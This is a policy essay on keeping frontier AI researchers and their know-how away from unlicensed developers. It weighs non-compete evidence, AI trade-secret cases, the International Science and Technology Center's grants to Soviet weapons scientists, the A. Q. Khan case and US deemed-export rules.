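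Emigration rose most among the more valuable inventors. Relative to the comparison states, it rose by 236 percent among inventors with more than the median number of collaborators and by 37 percent among the rest. It rose by 187 percent among inventors whose patents attracted more citations than the median and by 46 percent among those below it. Leading inventors probably have better offers from outside the state and more to lose by staying.

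These large ratios describe rare events. After the reform, about 3 in every 1,000 Michigan patents showed a move to a non-enforcing state, compared with roughly 1.6 if Michigan had followed the trend in the comparison states. Michigan's own rate rose by only a third, and part of the doubling came from a fall in the comparison states. The study misses anyone who stopped patenting, and only 62 of the 1,527 moves it recorded out of Michigan between 1975 and 2005 were in computers and communications. Moving to another country is also harder than moving to another American state. There is good evidence that strict enforcement pushes some of the best people out, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how many AI researchers would leave.

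Employers could have this effect without going to court. Marx and colleagues met an engineer in the internet-search industry whose old firm in New York threatened him with legal action when a competitor offered him a job nearby. The competitor then offered him the job at its California office instead, and he took it.

### Silicon Valley and free movement

The law scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on non-competes was the original cause of Silicon Valley's rapid job-hopping and the open culture that grew up with it. Engineers took ideas from firm to firm, and the region learned faster than it would have if each company had kept its staff. He regarded the ban as a historical accident of hurried law-making in California's early years.

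Later research supports parts of this account. Marx and colleagues cite Stuart and Sorenson's finding that, after stock-market flotations and acquisitions, proportionally more new biotechnology firms appeared where non-competes were unenforceable. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found more movement between employers in California's computer industry than in other states, but cautioned that local culture might explain it. The Michigan studies strengthen the first step in Gilson's argument, that the law affects job moves, because Michigan's law changed while its culture presumably did not. But they do not show that banning non-competes would have produced a Silicon Valley elsewhere.

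Gilson admired the way staff moving between firms spread knowledge within a region. For a regulator this is a problem, because the same movement takes a licensed laboratory's methods to its unlicensed neighbours. California is now home to many of the leading AI developers and has its own law on frontier models, yet it forbids non-compete agreements, the most direct contractual means of keeping their staff in place.

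### What has happened in AI

Google DeepMind is based in London, where it can use the non-competes that California forbids. Former employees told Business Insider in 2025 that people working on projects such as its Gemini models often had six-month non-competes, and that senior researchers could have a year. TechSpot reports that some spent the period on garden leave with full pay. Google called its terms standard for the market.

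Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who was by then a vice president at Microsoft AI, urged staff not to sign contracts with non-competes. heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* reports his claim that DeepMind employees approached him every week in despair, asking how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. De Freitas worked for a competitor that was hiring, so he had an interest in helping them leave. Nobody has published a count of researchers who left Britain because of these contracts.

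California employers have to rely on trade-secret law instead of non-competes, and xAI's attempt to use it against OpenAI failed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information to new jobs at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026) reports that she found no allegations about what OpenAI itself had done. She dismissed the amended version in June and did not allow another. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

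According to the litigator Sarah Tishler, hiring from a competitor is not in itself misappropriation, and xAI had to show that OpenAI actually received and used its secrets (Beck Reed Riden, *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v. OpenAI lawsuit*). A plaintiff can rarely show that before a court orders the defendant to hand over documents. xAI has also sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, over information related to its Grok models, and Konduparty (2026) reports that he denies wrongdoing. Suing an individual is easier when that person's copying has left evidence, but it leaves the new employer free to keep hiring.

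The criminal case against Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, did have such a trail. Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022, while a Chinese technology start-up was trying to recruit him, and continued for about a year. The files described the chips, networking and software in the data centres where Google trains its large models. In 2023 he founded his own company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document that cited "experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform" and proposed replicating and upgrading the platform. Ding had an intern use his badge so that he would appear to be at work, and he copied the material to his own computer shortly before he left Google in December 2023.

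A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge but upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Chhabria exceeded the standard range of zero to six months because he thought it did not reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret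 theft*.

Even this unusually well-documented case took nearly three years from Ding's departure to his sentence. The prosecution also depended on files, and prosecutors would have had far less to show a jury if Ding had memorised what he needed or sold only his experience. South Korea and Taiwan have gone further with criminal laws on chip secrets.

### Could a licensing system rely on these tools?

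These laws provide some protection, because a year's garden leave makes a researcher's knowledge less current. If computing needs kept halving every eight months, as in the RAND estimate, a researcher who sat out a year would return with methods that needed nearly three times as much computing as the newest ones. After six months, they would need about 1.7 times as much. Tacit knowledge probably ages more slowly.

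These restrictions nevertheless often block the wrong moves. Non-competes typically list the competitors a person may not join. For DeepMind, those would be companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which a licensing system would cover anyway. The list may omit a small start-up or an unfamiliar foreign laboratory.

Employers also decide whether to enforce their rights, and they do so when it benefits them. A company may let a founder go on friendly terms, invest in the new venture or settle a lawsuit for money. In an acqui-hire, the old employer normally agrees to the departures as part of the deal. None of these decisions requires anyone to consider whether the new employer can handle dangerous technology safely. Criminal prosecutors can act on the public's behalf, but they usually need the company's help to prove what was secret and who took it. Google says it co-operated in Ding's case.

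Trade-secret law also covers less than a safety regulator would want. It does not protect a dangerous method once someone has published it, and a competitor who discovers the method independently may use it. The law does not treat a researcher's general skill as the employer's property. A judge can award Google damages for stolen designs without considering whether the recipient tests its models.

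A legislature could adapt these tools by requiring each licensed developer to give senior researchers six months' paid leave before they joined an unlicensed one. Only the regulator could waive the requirement. Moves between licensed developers would be exempt, although a non-compete usually aims to prevent moves to such rivals. California would probably have to amend its ban on non-competes first, or Congress would have to override it. The rule would also have to apply in most of the places where researchers want to work, since the Michigan results suggest that some of the most sought-after researchers would otherwise move to places without it. Someone who emigrated and ignored the restriction might lose pay or shares, but a foreign court would have little reason to enforce it.

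### The case for letting people leave

Any such restriction would burden researchers who had done nothing wrong. Marx, in *Science Policy Research Report*, argues that non-competes place a substantial burden on workers without clear compensation. A survey of engineers found that about 70 percent of the time, firms asked for the clause only after the applicant had accepted the job and had little bargaining power left. Garden leave is fairer because the employer keeps paying the researcher, but a year away from a fast-moving field can still damage a career.

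Employers and regions lose as well. INSEAD Knowledge's *Why non-compete agreements are not always good business*, by one of the emigration study's co-authors, raises the possibility that good people avoid places where non-competes are common. The CMA, Britain's competition authority, told the government in its response to the 2025 working paper that access to talent is critical for fast-growing companies. If Britain wants frontier developers besides DeepMind, it has reason to worry about contracts that keep DeepMind's researchers from joining competitors for a year.

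The strongest argument for free movement in AI is that researchers' safety objections carry more weight when management knows they can leave and continue their work elsewhere. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic the same month. A one-year non-compete would have kept him out of almost every laboratory where he could have done similar research.

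Whistleblower protection does not replace the freedom to change employers. American law lets an employee disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government to report a suspected violation of law, but much of what worries safety researchers may be legal. People who think their laboratory is too cautious can also resign, and a court could not reliably distinguish departing staff by motive. A rule could restrict moves by destination, but it could delay people who leave to start new companies. If the United States had restricted moves to unlicensed developers, Leike could still have joined Anthropic in 2024, because Anthropic would presumably have held a licence by then. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI to start a company with no models and no licence, would have had to wait.

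## The International Science and Technology Center and the Soviet weapons scientists

In the 1990s the United States, Japan and the European Community tried to give scientists who had worked on Soviet nuclear, chemical and biological weapons less reason to leave. Through the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, they paid the scientists to do civilian research, usually at the institutes that already employed them. The centre had no power to stop anyone from leaving, whereas non-compete clauses and court orders are meant to prevent researchers from taking their skills elsewhere.

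### The fear of 1991 and 1992

The Soviet Union had financed several hundred weapons institutes that its successor states could not afford after it collapsed in 1991. *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), a review by the US National Research Council, reports that many institutes were operating on 25 to 50 percent of their 1980 budgets. A mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month, and salaries often arrived months late. Western governments worried that scientists struggling to support their families would sell their expertise to Iran, Iraq, North Korea or a terrorist group.

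The centre estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 people in Russia had formed the core of research on these weapons, and that another 40,000 to 50,000 had knowledge a hostile state might want. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the biological weapons laboratory at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 because he was desperate for work. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts the episode and suggests that nothing came of it.

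Germany first proposed an international programme in 1991. The European Community soon took Germany's place in the talks with the United States and Russia, and Japan joined. The four parties signed the centre's founding agreement in Moscow on 27 November 1992. Many members of Russia's parliament objected that staff with diplomatic status could spy without fear of punishment, and that foreign auditors would get into highly sensitive sites. President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in autumn 1993 before it had ratified the agreement, so the four parties started the centre under a provisional protocol. It opened in March 1994. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine set up a similar centre in Kyiv, which began financing projects in 1995.

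The agreement, which the National Research Council reprinted, required Russia's written consent to every project on its territory. Each donor chose which projects to finance instead of paying into a common pool. Russia provided a building, exempted the grants from tax, and promised the centre and its donors access to the projects they paid for. Any party could withdraw on six months' notice.

### How a grant worked

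The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, examined 35 projects at nine institutes in Russia and Ukraine. Its *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) describes how projects move from proposal to audit.

A team of scientists submitted a proposal through their institute to their own government, which had to approve it and certify which members of the team were senior weapons scientists. The centre then sent the proposal to the donors. In Washington, officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments checked whether it conflicted with American policy and whether the research could help anyone build weapons. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. They also recommended against proposals from teams in which fewer than half the scientists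 had been senior weapons scientists. American scientists judged the quality of the research.

Before a board meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met its criteria, and financed only 31. The donors' representatives on the governing board made the final decisions together.

Once the centre's director had signed a project agreement, the scientists kept timesheets and their institute sent quarterly reports to the centre, which checked them and paid each scientist directly, into a personal bank account. Senior weapons scientists received an average of $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. The institute could claim no more than 10 percent of the project's cost for overheads such as heating. Direct payment made it hard for a director to divert the grant, although the National Research Council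 noted that directors sometimes shifted a grant-holder's other pay to keep incomes roughly equal.

Centre staff visited each project at least once, interviewed scientists in private, and compared timesheets with financial reports. American defence auditors carried out another 84 audits in 1999 and 2000. In the most serious violation the Kyiv centre had found, a scientist charged a project for time he spent in hospital, and he repaid the money. At one Russian institute, some scientists could not show that they had worked the time they claimed, and the State Department stopped financing new projects there until the institute resolved the problem.

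The auditors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice and could see only records about the project itself, which left out most of the scientists' work. GAO counted 6,544 senior scientists on projects financed by the State Department in 2000. Three-quarters worked 100 days or fewer on those projects, and only 207 worked 200 days or more. The agreements did not forbid them to work on Russian nuclear weapons for the rest of the year, and the State Department had no formal way to find out whom else they worked for.

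The grant therefore covered an individual, but only for the hours that person worked on one project. Scientists who resigned had no duty under it and could take everything they knew with them.

### Russia leaves

By the mid-2000s Russia needed the money less. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a study of a related American programme, reports that a senior official at Russia's atomic energy agency told auditors the country's economy was strong and its scientists no longer posed a risk. President Dmitry Medvedev announced in 2010 that Russia would withdraw from the centre, and Russia left in 2015.

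The remaining members moved the headquarters to Astana, Kazakhstan, and replaced the 1992 treaty with the *Agreement Continuing the International Science and Technology Center*. The centre still finances research and training, but its work is now mostly on nuclear, biological and chemical safety and security, much of it in Central Asia and the Caucasus. It is no longer chiefly a source of income for former Soviet weapons scientists.

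When Russia left, the centre lost access to the country with the most weapons scientists, and the other members could not prevent this. Even before then, some institutes had been out of reach because the centre needed Russian consent. GAO found that four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry had never submitted a proposal. So the scientists whose work most worried the donors could be the hardest to pay.

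### What the evaluations measured

By the end of 2000, American money given through the centre had supported about 9,700 senior weapons scientists, and money from all sources had supported about 21,000. Estimates of the number of senior weapons scientists at the time of the Soviet collapse ranged from 30,000 to 75,000, so American money had reached between 13 and 32 percent of them. The State Department thought that all the donors together had reached about half.

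The National Research Council committee that assessed the centre in 1996 visited 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists. Grants supported researchers for half their time on average. The committee concluded that the centre had given weapons scientists meaningful civilian work, and it recommended that the United States keep financing the centre until at least 2003. The assessment was good evidence about conditions inside the institutes. But the scientists it described were living on the centre's grants and so had an incentive to praise it, and the committee had no comparison group to show what they would have done otherwise.

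The committee's figures also suggest that few scientists were emigrating. Employment in the former Soviet Union's research institutes fell by 40 percent between 1989 and 1993, but only just over 2,000 people a year emigrated from Russia's science sector. Far more found other work at home. Glenn Schweitzer, the centre's first executive director, wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. His former role made him well informed but not neutral. Official statistics could also miss the few people who mattered. A Pentagon adviser cited by *Issues in Science and Technology* said that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to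 countries that wanted such weapons.

The centre spent much of its money where emigration was already difficult. Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's two nuclear weapons design laboratories, received the largest number of grants. Both were in remote, closed cities, and the National Research Council thought scientists at Arzamas-16 were less likely than others to go abroad because the state controlled their movements tightly. Only 7 percent of the people on grants came from chemical or biological weapons work, which the Council considered too few given the threat. The centre had reason to concentrate on the people who knew most about nuclear weapons, but this makes its effect on emigration harder to separate from the effect of Russian controls.

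#### Emergency grants to Soviet scientists

The best evidence that small grants can change scientists' careers comes from another programme, in which the financier George Soros paid for emergency grants to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists shortly after the country broke up. Each grant was $500, or five months' pay at the salary the National Research Council later reported. A formula decided who was eligible, so Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared scientists just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should have been similar in most other ways, so any large difference between them afterwards was probably due to the grant.

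The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cut-off and made them significantly more likely to stay in science, and these effects were long-lasting. Earlier studies elsewhere had found negligible effects, but Ganguli argues that grants can achieve this much when other funding is very low. She studied Soviet scientists generally, however, and measured publications and careers. A scientist who stayed in research might still have worked on weapons or advised a foreign government.

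#### A survey on working for hostile states

Deborah Ball, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber asked more directly about the danger the centre was meant to reduce. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), they surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. Roughly 20 percent said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, but Russian grants made no such difference.

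The last result suggests that money alone did not change scientists' minds. Western grants also brought foreign collaborators, travel to conferences and recognition abroad, and the National Research Council's committee had believed that such contact made scientists less likely to accept offers from hostile governments. Another explanation is that Western reviewers tended to choose scientists who already had Western contacts or sympathies. A survey taken at one time cannot easily distinguish the two explanations. Scientists who said they would consider a job might not have taken it, and some may have hidden their willingness from the interviewers.

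The survey's sponsor also had an interest in the results. According to a White House review of American programmes, Ball conducted a 2003 survey, apparently this one, under contract to the State Department office that managed American policy on the centres.

None of these studies counted actual transfers of weapons knowledge. Such transfers are secret, and those that a grant prevented are hard to count. GAO (2001) testified to Congress that the State and Energy departments' programmes had difficulty showing conclusively that they were stopping the spread of weapons expertise. The evidence supports the narrower claims that the grants raised incomes, that grants of this kind kept people in science, and that scientists with Western grants expressed less interest in working for hostile states.

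### Paying the wrong people

The US Energy Department began a sister programme in 1994, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. It supplemented weapons scientists' salaries, as the centre did, but also brought in American companies to create lasting private-sector jobs. By April 2007 the department claimed to have supported more than 16,770 people and created 2,790 jobs.

GAO examined 207 of the programme's 929 projects and could obtain or reconstruct full payment records for 97. Those records covered 6,453 people, who received $25.1 million.

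| Group | People | Payments received |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction | 3,472 (54%) | $10.1 million (40%) |
| Born in 1970 or later | 972 (15%) | $3.6 million (14%) |

The two groups may overlap. Anyone in the second was at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed, so they are unlikely to have helped build its weapons. On one $1 million project to develop an accelerator, 66 of the 75 people paid claimed no weapons background. Under the department's own guidance, at least 60 percent of participants should have had relevant experience from before 1991, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short. The job figures were also doubtful. The department reported 350 new jobs at one Russian institute, but officials there could account for only 160, most of them part-time.

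John Dingell, who chaired the House energy committee, accused the programme of paying younger Russian weapons scientists, according to the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2008). The Energy Department accepted most of GAO's recommendations but rejected its call to reassess whether the programme was still needed, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008). Officials at Lawrence Livermore argued that younger scientists belonged in the programme because older colleagues could pass weapons expertise on to them.

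That argument has some force if weapons skill depends on apprenticeship, but it would justify paying almost any young scientist at a weapons institute, with no obvious limit. A better defence is that the 54 percent figure is based on what people declared. The Russian and Ukrainian governments increasingly resisted such declarations, and three officials at American laboratories believed that Russian law forbade them to ask about a participant's background. Some people with weapons experience may therefore have kept quiet about it. The projects GAO reviewed were also not a random sample, so the percentage may not hold for the whole programme. Still, the department could not establish whom it had paid, which was a serious failing in a programme meant for a particular group of people.

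The Moscow and Kyiv centres had stricter rules, requiring a government to certify each senior weapons scientist. But the State Department could not independently check those certificates, and the governments and institutes that supplied the information stood to gain from the grants.

### Paying weapons institutes

Some members of Congress worried instead that Western money would free Russian money for weapons. Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, which summarises a 1999 GAO audit, reports that some scientists on the Energy Department's programme had continued to assist weapons programmes in Russia and other countries, and that the department had spent 63 percent of the money in the United States. Congress then barred the programme from paying people who were still developing chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them, or who had never worked on weapons of mass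 destruction.

Officials at the Moscow centre replied that they had never intended to stop all weapons research in Russia, only to give scientists other work so that fewer would be tempted to sell their knowledge abroad. The National Research Council found no evidence that the centre's money had supported military work. This counts against the charge that institutes diverted the grants, but the grants may still have made it easier for Russia to keep its weapons institutes open. In 2007, officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO interviewed said that the Energy Department's money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

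People still disagreed about the centre's value after Russia had decided to leave. A critic told Lincoln Daily News (2011) that the support for weapons institutes had probably undone whatever good the aid had achieved. Another person interviewed for the article said that Russia's military institutes posed little threat to the United States compared with the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea. Adriaan van der Meer, then the centre's director, credited it with creating a civilian research community in Russia almost from scratch.

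The programme worked partly through the subsidy, because scientists whose institute had closed would have had more reason to look for work abroad. The subsidy was easier to accept for a government that feared new nuclear states more than Russia's own arsenal. Russia's later relations with the West make fear of its arsenal look more reasonable than it did in 2011.

### How much can one scientist take?

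The donors assumed that a weapons scientist who moved abroad could give another country much of what it needed to build weapons. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two Edinburgh sociologists, questioned that in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed current and retired designers at the American weapons laboratories, who described their work as a matter of judgement because computer programs could not fully predict how a new design would behave. Designers learned which approximations to trust by working beside experienced colleagues for years and comparing their predictions with the results of test explosions.

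Much of this knowledge belonged to groups, since a bomb also needs metallurgists, explosives specialists, machinists and others who each know part of the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all design stopped and the experienced people died without successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented". Later designers could read the old documents but would have to rediscover much of the skill.

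The early history of the bomb gives them some support. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet scientists did not test a copy until 1949. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war. But each country also needed time to build reactors and produce plutonium, so the delays can't show how much time was spent acquiring skill.

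If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a single emigrant is less dangerous than the donors feared, and a whole team that moves together is much more dangerous. The National Research Council worried more about individuals, and warned that one or two people like Fuchs could do real damage. Fuchs did his damage without emigrating to the Soviet Union, and a grant probably wouldn't have stopped him, because he acted from political conviction.

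Scientists can also pass on tacit knowledge at home, and paying them to stay does not prevent this. Parrish and Robinson (2000) described a shift in Russia from emigration to "brain drain through training", in which foreign students learned weapons-related skills at institutions in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

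### A. Q. Khan

The career of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, is the strongest evidence against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. In 1972 he joined an engineering company in Amsterdam that did work for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German venture that enriched uranium in gas centrifuges. He visited Urenco's Dutch plant at Almelo and helped translate secret German documents about a more advanced centrifuge. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help, and he went home at the end of 1975.

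Khan took centrifuge designs with him. He also knew which European companies made the parts, and he kept writing to former colleagues with technical questions. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because prosecutors had not served the summons properly. By then Pakistan was enriching uranium, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

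Without Khan, Pakistan would probably have taken much longer to build a working centrifuge. But he also needed a great deal that he could not bring with him. The government gave him money, political protection and a new laboratory at Kahuta, where a large staff of engineers spent years getting the machines to run reliably. His buyers obtained special steel, magnets and electronics from foreign suppliers, many of them in Europe. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, a separate organisation, developed a bomb and much of the uranium supply. China is widely reported to have provided a tested weapon design and some highly enriched uranium.

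Khan later sold the technology himself, and some customers did better with it than others. Libya bought centrifuge components and drawings of a bomb from his network, but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up the programme in December 2003. Pakistan had a determined state and many capable engineers to turn the designs into machines, while Libya had far fewer such engineers, although it also had less time. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument therefore still explains why buying designs is not enough. But one person's departure can be dangerous, because the country that person joins may already have everyone else it needs.

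A grant programme would hardly have affected Khan, who had a good job in a rich country and appears to have acted mainly out of national loyalty. Tighter security at his employer might have stopped him, since he saw documents he should not have been allowed to see. This favours entity-based rules, which can require such security before a researcher leaves.

### Could a centre pay AI researchers?

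No detailed proposal for an AI equivalent of the centre is widely known. Proposals for a "CERN for AI", a shared international laboratory named after the European physics centre, come closest because they would give researchers public jobs. But their usual purpose is to carry out advanced research, not to keep people away from unregulated developers.

#### Pay

The centre's $22 a day could change a scientist's life because the alternative was often a few dollars or nothing. Leading AI researchers have very well-paid alternatives, including shares in their own companies. Between 1994 and March 2001, all the donors to the two centres together spent $328.5 million on projects. Mirendil alone raised more than three times as much within five months, though inflation accounts for some of the difference. A similar programme that paid 1,000 AI researchers $500,000 a year each would cost $500 million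 annually, and many of the most sought-after would probably turn it down. Those with the weakest offers elsewhere would be the most likely to accept, so the programme could pay the wrong people even if it checked backgrounds carefully.

#### Numbers

Frontier AI researchers are probably far fewer than the tens of thousands of weapons scientists the donors hoped to reach, so they would be easier to identify and contact. But in a smaller group each refusal matters more, and Khan's career illustrates that danger better than the mass emigration the donors feared in 1992.

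#### State employment

Almost all Soviet weapons scientists worked for the state, in institutes whose location and general purpose Western governments could often find out. One government could therefore certify their experience and agree to inspections. Most leading AI researchers in the United States and Britain work for private companies. A similar centre for AI researchers would need those companies to identify who knew their most valuable methods, and outsiders could use that list for recruiting. It would also need the consent of each country where it operated. A state that wanted to attract AI researchers could refuse, as the Russian defence ministry's biological institutes in effect did.

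#### Demand

AI researchers can openly join any of dozens of developers, whereas Russian bomb designers had few potential foreign employers, most of which had to recruit in secret. The centre's distinction between weapons work and civilian work would also be hard to apply to AI. The National Research Council found a similar problem in biology, where offensive and defensive research are virtually indistinguishable until the last stages of making a weapon. An AI researcher who accepted a grant to design a medical model could be practising the same training methods that make a general-purpose model more powerful.

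The comparison would be closer if a government suddenly ended researchers' work, for instance by refusing a large developer a licence or banning a kind of research. Many skilled people might then lose their jobs at once, as they did in Russia, while developers in other countries were still hiring. Grants for safety research could keep some of them at home and would cost little compared with the investment the government had just halted. Ganguli's results suggest that such grants have the most effect soon after other funding disappears, so the money would have to be ready before the ban took effect. The Moscow centre opened more than two years after the Soviet collapse.

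## The American deemed-export rule and its brief extension to AI models

The Moscow centre could pay scientists to stay at home but could not forbid them to share what they knew, as American export law sometimes does. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. A company may need a licence to ship a controlled machine to China. It may also need one to explain the machine to a Chinese employee in California, because the law treats that explanation as an export to China, known as a deemed export.

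The deemed-export duty depends on the technology and on the nationality of the person who learns about it, so it applies equally to a five-person start-up and to Google. In January 2025 BIS extended export controls to the weights of the largest AI models, with an exemption for employees that depended on where their company was headquartered. BIS never enforced that control and formally removed it in November 2026.

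### What counts as a release

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company makes a deemed export when it releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Technology here means information needed to develop, make or use a product. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. A foreign engineer can therefore run a program without a deemed export, but her employer might need a licence to show her its source code.

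Technology can be released through inspection, conversation or documents, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*. An inspection counts only if it reveals the technology, so letting a visitor walk past a closed machine is not a release. Giving someone a password that opens controlled files requires the same permission as giving them the files.

Whether a release needs a licence depends on the Commerce Control List, which sorts technology into categories and sets the countries for which each is restricted. An employer may need a licence to show a document to a Chinese engineer but not to a British one. Technology not on the list usually needs a licence only for an embargoed country, a prohibited use or a recipient the government has blacklisted.

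For deemed exports, a person's country is that of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Someone born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen is treated as Canadian. The separate American rules on arms exports are stricter and count every citizenship the person has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. In unclear cases, the Bureau of Industry and Security looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to its *Deemed exports*.

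An employer can show any controlled technology to American citizens and permanent residents, whatever their country of birth, and to people with protected status, such as refugees, without a deemed-export licence.

The party that releases the technology, in practice nearly always the employer, must apply for the licence. When it petitions for certain work visas, the employer must also certify whether it will need a licence for the person it wants to hire, as the New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* describes. This certification can help the government notice a problem before the job starts, but it relies on the employer to classify its technology correctly.

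### Published work and fundamental research

The regulations do not cover published information or work on its way to publication, such as a manuscript sent to a journal or a talk submitted to an open conference. Once a company publishes a training method, anyone can therefore discuss it with anyone else.

A related exclusion protects fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and on which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The principle dates from a 1985 Reagan administration directive, under which the government should normally control sensitive university research by classifying it and otherwise leave it open.

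The exclusion covers research results, but not controlled technology given to researchers for the work. A university laboratory that borrows a company's secret design still has to consider who sees it. A sponsor may briefly review a paper to protect a patent or remove its own confidential information. If the researchers give the sponsor a wider right to block publication, they lose the exclusion until that restriction ends. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, says they also lose it if they accept limits on the research team's citizenship.

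The exclusion matters less inside a frontier AI company, because a result becomes subject to the regulations once the company decides to keep it proprietary, as it does with any algorithmic secret. Sharing such a result needs a licence only if the method also appears in a restricted category. The Control List has long covered technology for designing and making advanced chips, but it has no general category for methods of training AI models.

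### An engineer who moves twice

Suppose a Chinese citizen on a work visa joins firm A, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. Before firm A shows her controlled technology, it must obtain a licence that describes what she will learn. The licence will probably carry conditions, such as which projects she may see, and firm A must enforce them. She does not have to apply for anything herself.

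She then resigns and joins firm B, an American competitor. Firm A's licence does not transfer to firm B, which must obtain its own before showing her its controlled technology, even if that technology closely resembles what she already knows. Firm B must also make the certification if it petitions for her visa. If she has become a permanent resident by then, neither company needs a licence for her.

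A researcher who moves from firm A to firm B can describe firm A's methods from memory to an American colleague without making an export, although firm A might sue her for revealing trade secrets. If the colleague is a foreign national, the same conversation could be an unlicensed deemed export, and she would be responsible for it. Firm B's safety record makes no difference in either case.

Finally she goes home to work for a Chinese company. Taking controlled files with her would be an export and require a licence. She would also need permission to explain the technology to her new colleagues, because a release abroad counts as an export and firm A's licence did not authorise her to pass the information on. Firms A and B no longer have a duty to supervise her, and she alone is responsible for complying. American officials can do little about a breach unless she travels, keeps assets in the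 United States or works for a company that depends on American suppliers.

An older version of the regulations went further. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from an association of research universities, reproduces a clause that counted applying "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" abroad as a release. Read literally, it could have covered the engineer's ordinary work in a Chinese factory. BIS rewrote its definitions in 2016, and the current text has no such clause. She can now use her judgement and experience at home as long as she does not reveal controlled technology. In practice this limit is hard to apply, because a colleague who watches her solve a problem may learn the technology too.

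### Licences, audits and the universities

The most detailed public audit of the system dates from 2002, when GAO reported that the Commerce Department had approved 822 applications for deemed-export licences in fiscal year 2001 and rejected three. Chinese nationals accounted for 72 percent of the approvals, mostly to work with advanced computing, electronics, telecommunications or information security. The approval rate of over 99 percent could mean that officials were lenient or that companies applied only when they expected to succeed.

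Almost all the licences carried security conditions. Senior officials told the auditors that staff did not regularly visit companies to check compliance, because they had other priorities and too few people, and some conditions were by nature hard to enforce. The department had also screened thousands of visa applications from abroad and picked out 160 cases for investigation, but it had no system for tracking the outcomes. It did not screen thousands of applications to change visa status from foreigners already in the United States. The engineer's move from firm A to firm B can involve this kind of domestic filing.

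Nobody knows how many unlicensed releases take place, since most would be conversations that leave no record. The best-known prosecution came under the arms-export rules. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, after he let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work on an Air Force project for drones. He received a four-year prison sentence. The case illustrates that the burden falls on the person who shares the technology. The government prosecuted Roth, an American, rather than the students who learned it from him.

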